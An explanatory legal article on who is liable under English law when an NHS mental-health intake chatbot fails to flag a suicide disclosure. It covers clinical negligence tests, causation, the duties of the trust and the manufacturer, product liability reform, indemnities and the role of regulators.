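#### Did the trust fall below the standard?

Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, clinicians are not negligent if they acted in a way that a responsible body of their profession would accept as proper. Under *Bolitho* (1997), a judge can still reject that body's opinion if it does not withstand logical analysis. In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), an analysis for clinical negligence cases, the law firm Clyde & Co expects *Bolam* to remain central. Experts would give evidence on what a reasonable professional should have done, and the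 court would take official guidance into account.

No clinician made a decision about the man, so the argument would be about how the trust had organised the service. His family could call experts who say a clinician should read every referral, which Wysa says happens with its product. The trust could call experts from services that rely on flags. Reading the 8,575 unflagged conversations at ten minutes each would take about 1,430 hours a year, or roughly four-fifths of a full-time post, and the trust could say it had spent the money on night cover instead.

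*Bolitho* would then matter. Reading only the conversations that scored just below the flagging threshold would have taken 160 hours a year and found 15 of the 25 missed disclosures. A trust that considered this and chose to spend those hours on something else has a defence, but one that never considered it will struggle to show that its approach was logical.

The trust would use the hazard log to show that it had considered missed disclosures and chosen controls for them, and the other side would use it to show that the trust knew they would happen.

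#### Would a phone call have saved him?

The family must show that he would probably have lived if the trust had taken proper care, which means a chance of more than 50%. English courts do not award partial compensation for a smaller chance in cases like this, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Gregg v Scott* (2005).

If the experts agree that a prompt call would save 40 in every 100 patients in his position, his family loses, because he would probably have died anyway. If the figure is 55, the family receives full compensation. At the lower figure, the trust could win all 100 such cases even though a prompt call would have saved about 40 of the patients.

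His suicide does not by itself defeat the claim. In *Reeves* (1999), the House of Lords found the police liable for the suicide of a prisoner they knew to be at risk, though it halved the damages because the prisoner had acted deliberately.

According to Clyde & Co, the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why a claimant could not succeed on the easier test of showing that AI made a "material contribution" to the harm. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), a barrister's summary, adds that a court might relax the rules where an AI system is so opaque that it is scientifically impossible to show what would otherwise have happened. The court could draw on *Fairchild* (2002), in which employees who developed cancer from asbestos had to prove only that each employer had materially increased the risk.

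These tests would probably not help this family much, because the hardest thing to prove is what a suicidal man would have done after a phone call. That would be just as uncertain if a receptionist had lost a paper form.

The software's opacity matters more in proving why it missed the message. Courts can read a claimant's evidence generously when the defendant's own breach of duty has made something hard to prove. If the manufacturer should have recorded which model and instructions it was running that Sunday and did not, a judge may be more willing to accept the family's account. If that version was saved, experts may also be able to run the man's message through it many times to see whether the miss was a one-off error or a consistent fault that earlier testing might have found.

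Compensation for a death depends mainly on who relied on the person for money and care, so the size of the payment is a poor measure of how serious the failure was. The man's partner and daughter could claim for the loss of his support, but the parents of a single 24-year-old might receive little more than funeral costs.

### Whose mistakes the trust has to pay for

An employer is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence at work. If a duty clinician carelessly clears a flag, the family can sue the trust without suing the clinician. But a trust cannot be vicariously liable for a chatbot, because AI is not a legal person and so cannot be negligent.

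The Taskforce also gives another basis for liability when a chatbot is at fault, which Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) identifies as new in the final version. A hospital has a "non-delegable" duty to its patients, which means it is still liable to them if it pays another organisation to do part of the work and that organisation does it negligently. In the Taskforce's example, a trust buys an AI diagnostic tool and uses it in patient care. The trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care it has taken on.

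Screening referrals for risk looks very similar. A patient who types into a chatbot on an NHS page depends on the trust, has no say over which company the trust uses, and may not know one is involved.

An organisation is liable under this duty only if, among other conditions, the contractor was negligent in the very task delegated to it. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) traces the test to the Supreme Court's decision in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), about a girl who suffered a severe brain injury at a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. A missed disclosure does not prove negligence. If a careful manufacturer's software finds 95% of disclosures, it will still miss the other 5%, and if the trust was careful too, the man's family may have no successful claim against anyone.

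Clyde & Co describes much the same gap for clinicians. If a clinician reasonably relied on a tool that was wrong, the clinician was not negligent and the claim fails. A court might close the gap by reading the Taskforce's example broadly and holding a trust liable for any defect in its software, but that would go further than *Woodland*.

### What NHS Resolution covers, and the records it wants

NHS Resolution's schemes cover all NHS clinical services, including those that use AI, so they would normally pay if the family won against the trust. They also cover pilots and research involving a member's patients. Staff who use AI in ways the trust has not approved are still covered, as long as they are treating NHS patients in the course of their employment. The schemes do not pay to defend criminal charges where someone's wilful departure from the trust's processes amounts, or allegedly amounts,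 to gross negligence.

According to NHS Resolution, patients are "far more likely" to bring negligence claims against the treating organisation than against AI developers. Its guidance does not explain why, but there are good reasons. The family knows which service the man contacted and may never have heard of the manufacturer. The trust's duty to its patients is well established, whereas a developer's has to be argued case by case. NHS Resolution can also pay a large award, which a small software company may not be able to afford.

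The guidance lists records that organisations should keep. Several could decide arguments in this case.

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Which tool was in use, and which version | Whether the trust had assessed the software that missed the message |
| A log of contracts and permitted uses | Whether relying on flags alone was an approved use |
| Material the tool points patients to | Which crisis contacts the man saw |
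| Staff training | Whether staff knew that an unflagged patient could be at risk |
| Measures and limits used to watch for declining performance | Whether anyone should already have noticed a fault |

NHS Resolution also asks organisations to report potential AI claims early, because it has little experience of them. A trust that knows a patient died after an unread disclosure should therefore report the death without waiting for a solicitor's letter.

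### The manufacturer's share

#### A duty of care to someone it never met

The family could also sue the manufacturer in negligence. In the Taskforce's example about reading scans, a developer may owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that its product was likely to make harmful errors that clinicians would find hard to spot. Missed disclosures fit this description well because they sit among thousands of conversations that nobody reads.

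The law firm Pinsent Masons reports the Taskforce's view that the more a system does without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. An intake chatbot conducts each conversation alone and selects which ones a person will see.

The manufacturer could still defend itself by showing that it had designed and tested the software with reasonable care. According to Mandagere, a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict the way the software failed. The manufacturer's DCB0129 hazard log would show that it had predicted missed disclosures in general, but it might have a better argument that a failure to recognise an unusual phrase was hard to predict.

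The company that supplied the underlying language model is less likely to be sued. Whittaker reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that makers of narrow applications are more exposed to liability than developers of general models.

#### Why the Consumer Protection Act fits software badly

Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a person injured by an exploding kettle needs to prove only that the kettle was defective and caused the injury, not that its maker was careless. This "strict" liability would be very useful to the man's family, because they would not have to argue about whether anyone took reasonable care.

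The Act was written for physical goods, and lawyers doubt that it covers software on its own. Marks & Clerk's *Doctors bots and the buck* reports a ruling that software is not a "product" under the Act. Clyde & Co thinks that a scanner with built-in AI might qualify, but that a chatbot used by a clinician may not. The company's liability could therefore depend on whether it sold its software as part of a physical device.

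Even if the chatbot were a product and strict liability meant the family did not have to prove fault, they would still have to show that it was less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. They could argue that anyone who tells an NHS service about a suicide plan expects the service to notice. The manufacturer could reply that no screening method catches everyone, and that it had told the trust how many disclosures its software missed.

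#### Reform

The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describes the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose". The Commission, which advises on reforming the law, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. Its *Product liability* provisionally proposes that "product" should include software and AI systems, whether supplied on a disc or digitally.

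The Commission also proposes letting courts presume a defect in cases with exceptional evidential difficulties, unless the company proves otherwise. That could help a family if the manufacturer no longer has the version of the model that missed the message. The Commission would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products.

It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to change the law. New rules are unlikely to apply to a chatbot supplied before they take effect, so this family probably won't benefit. A patient in Northern Ireland may be better placed, because the EU's revised product liability directive, which expressly covers software, is due to apply there from 9 December 2026.

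#### How the trust gets its money back

A trust that pays the family can try to recover some or all of the money from the manufacturer. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, it can ask a court to divide the damages fairly between parties who are liable for the same harm. If the damages are £400,000 and the court finds the manufacturer 60% responsible, the trust gets back £240,000. It gets nothing if the manufacturer would not have been liable to the family, for instance because it took reasonable care.

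An indemnity in the contract is often a better route, because the manufacturer can promise to pay for harm from a fault in its software whether or not it was negligent. However, if the contract limits the manufacturer's total liability to £100,000, including any contribution, the trust bears the other £300,000 of a £400,000 claim. The promise is also worth little if the company has no insurance and few assets.

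NHS Resolution tells organisations to require adequate indemnity cover and a clear route of recovery. *AI in UK Healthcare*, by NHS Midlands and Lancashire CSU, which supports NHS buyers, warns that contracts tend to cover performance and data protection but are less consistent about liability for harm. Where a contract does not mention this liability, the provider carries the risk.

If a chatbot manufacturer accepts unlimited liability to a trust but cannot get the same commitment from the company whose language model it uses, it has to cover the difference. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* describes this risk for application developers. A small manufacturer may respond by raising its prices or refusing the indemnity. A trust should find out during procurement whether either will happen, and should ask to see the insurance certificate as well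 as the indemnity clause.

### Four changes to the facts

#### The service never did its own assessment

The family's case on breach becomes much stronger, because it can point to DCB0160 as the standard the trust ignored. The trust might reply that most digital tools in the NHS have no safety case either, but that argument would be risky. *Bolam* protects responsible practice, which is not the same as common practice, and the trust would struggle to explain to a judge why it was logical to ask people about suicide without first working out who would read the answers.

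The family still has to prove that the missing assessment made a difference. If a proper assessment would have led the trust to have every referral read, the man's message would have reached a clinician. But if the trust would have kept the same arrangements after a proper assessment, the omission did not cause his death, and the claim based on it fails.

The CQC can treat the missing assessment as poor governance without deciding whether it caused a death. If the executive who approved the launch is a registered nurse or doctor, they may also have to explain the decision to a professional regulator.

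#### A clinician cleared a flag

Suppose the software worked, but the duty clinician read "I've picked the day", assumed it was about starting therapy, and returned the referral to the queue. The trust is vicariously liable for that decision if no responsible body of clinicians would have made it without phoning the patient. The manufacturer bears little responsibility unless the screen hid the rest of the message.

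The time available for each review would become important evidence. If the trust allowed two and a half minutes per flag when a proper reading takes ten, the family could argue that the trust itself had set up an unsafe system. That would not change who pays, but it would matter a great deal to the clinician if a professional regulator looked at the case.

#### The manufacturer knew about the fault

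Suppose another service had told the company two months earlier that its software missed messages about "picking a day", and the company had planned a correction for its next release but warned nobody. The company would then find it hard to deny that it owed patients a duty or that it had breached that duty.

The Taskforce cites a Canadian case, *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), as an example of how liability can be divided between a doctor and a supplier. The supplier had not adequately warned doctors that its breast implants could rupture. A chatbot manufacturer that keeps a known fault from its customers is in a similar position, because if the trust had been told, it could have had staff search for the phrase that afternoon.

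The trust may still have to pay the family first, even though it did nothing wrong, because the company was negligent in a task the trust had delegated to it. The trust would have a strong case for recovering most or all of the money from the company. The MHRA could investigate why the company had not acted on the earlier report. A professional regulator could also question the company's clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician, about what they knew.

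#### He used the chatbot for something it was not meant to do

The chatbot is for routine referrals, and its first page tells people in crisis to call 999 or NHS 111, so the trust and the manufacturer might argue that the man misused it. This is a weak defence if both had listed this misuse in their hazard logs, because the warning is only one control and they still had a duty to have others.

The argument is stronger if the trust, not the patient, used the chatbot beyond its intended purpose. For example, the manufacturer may have sold the chatbot to gather information, but the trust used its output to decide who could safely wait three weeks. NHS Resolution says the likely areas of challenge include use outside guidance, training or regulatory approval. The manufacturer may also refuse to pay under the indemnity, since such clauses often exclude uses the supplier did not approve.

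### Regulators and professional bodies

Regulators can act without a family having to prove anything. The CQC can inspect the service after a death and can prosecute a provider whose unsafe care exposes a patient to avoidable harm. The MHRA can act against a device that is not acceptably safe. But in the original case, neither may find a breach, because the service had assessed the risk and the manufacturer had disclosed it, so both had documented that a miss should be expected. The regulators would have more to investigate if there turned out to be 75 misses a year instead of 25.

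Professional regulators assess whether an individual is fit to practise now, so they consider what the person has learned since a mistake as well as the mistake itself. They cannot award compensation.

In the original case, regulators may have nobody to investigate, because no clinician saw the message. Many of the staff who might review flags are also outside statutory regulation. Psychological wellbeing practitioners, who give much of the treatment in Talking Therapies, are on registers run by professional associations. A practitioner removed from such a register would probably lose their NHS job, but no law stops them from offering therapy elsewhere.

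#### The clinical safety officer

The clinical safety officer's name is on the safety case, which makes them easy to identify and blame. A family would have little reason to sue an officer employed by the trust personally, since the trust is vicariously liable and able to pay. An officer supplied by a consultancy is not normally the trust's employee, so the contract should specify whose insurance would cover the officer's mistakes.

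Discipline is the more realistic personal risk. An officer can show that they did their job if they warned in writing that unflagged referrals would go unread for three weeks and their executive launched the chatbot anyway, but not if they signed a log without reading it.

A doctor who takes the role at a chatbot company should check their cover before starting. Medical Protection's *New position* (2025) sets out when the organisation will help its members with AI cases. It excludes claims about the design, build or distribution of an AI system, and it excludes fully autonomous systems, in which no clinician has oversight or the final decision. A chatbot that directs people in crisis elsewhere without a clinician seeing their messages could count as fully autonomous.

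#### The reviewing clinician

A clinician employed by a trust will not normally pay damages, but they may have to give evidence at an inquest, go through an internal investigation and wait months for a regulator's decision. Their best protection is the reason they recorded when they cleared the flag.

A clinician also needs to know what the tool is bad at. The Taskforce thinks professionals who do not understand an AI tool well enough will probably struggle to show that they used it with reasonable care. A reviewer who has never learned that the software misses hints is therefore more likely to be held accountable, even though the trust was responsible for the training.

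### Do clinicians take the blame for tools they did not choose?

Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors and dentists, argues in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) that clinicians risk becoming a "liability sink". A patient may sue them for rejecting good advice from an AI tool or for following bad advice. The developer, who controls how the tool works, is largely protected because software fits poorly within the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

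One of its two hypothetical cases resembles a chatbot failing to flag a risk. An AI tool screens a man's chest X-ray and highlights nothing. Reassured, the radiologist reports no significant abnormality apart from a feature with a harmless explanation. Six months later the man has incurable lung cancer, and a review of the original X-ray finds something that needed investigating. Medical Protection says both the radiologist and the developer should be liable, but fears that only the radiologist would be.

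It wants the government to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability, along the lines of the new EU directive. It argues that this would encourage developers to build safer tools and make clinicians more willing to use them. A white paper it supported also recommends that, until the law changes, AI tools should give clinicians information rather than recommendations.

NHS clinicians do not pay compensation claims themselves, and Medical Protection acknowledges that taxpayers would pay. The financial risk falls mainly on clinicians in private practice, whom Medical Protection indemnifies. Existing law also protects clinicians who reasonably relied on a tool. According to Mills & Reeve's summary, the Taskforce's overall view is that established principles can deal with AI without a special legal framework.

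Strict liability would not help much with the other three forms of accountability either. A clinician would still have to answer to a coroner and possibly a regulator, whoever compensated the family. Under present law, the patient has no remedy when a tool fails even though everyone took reasonable care.
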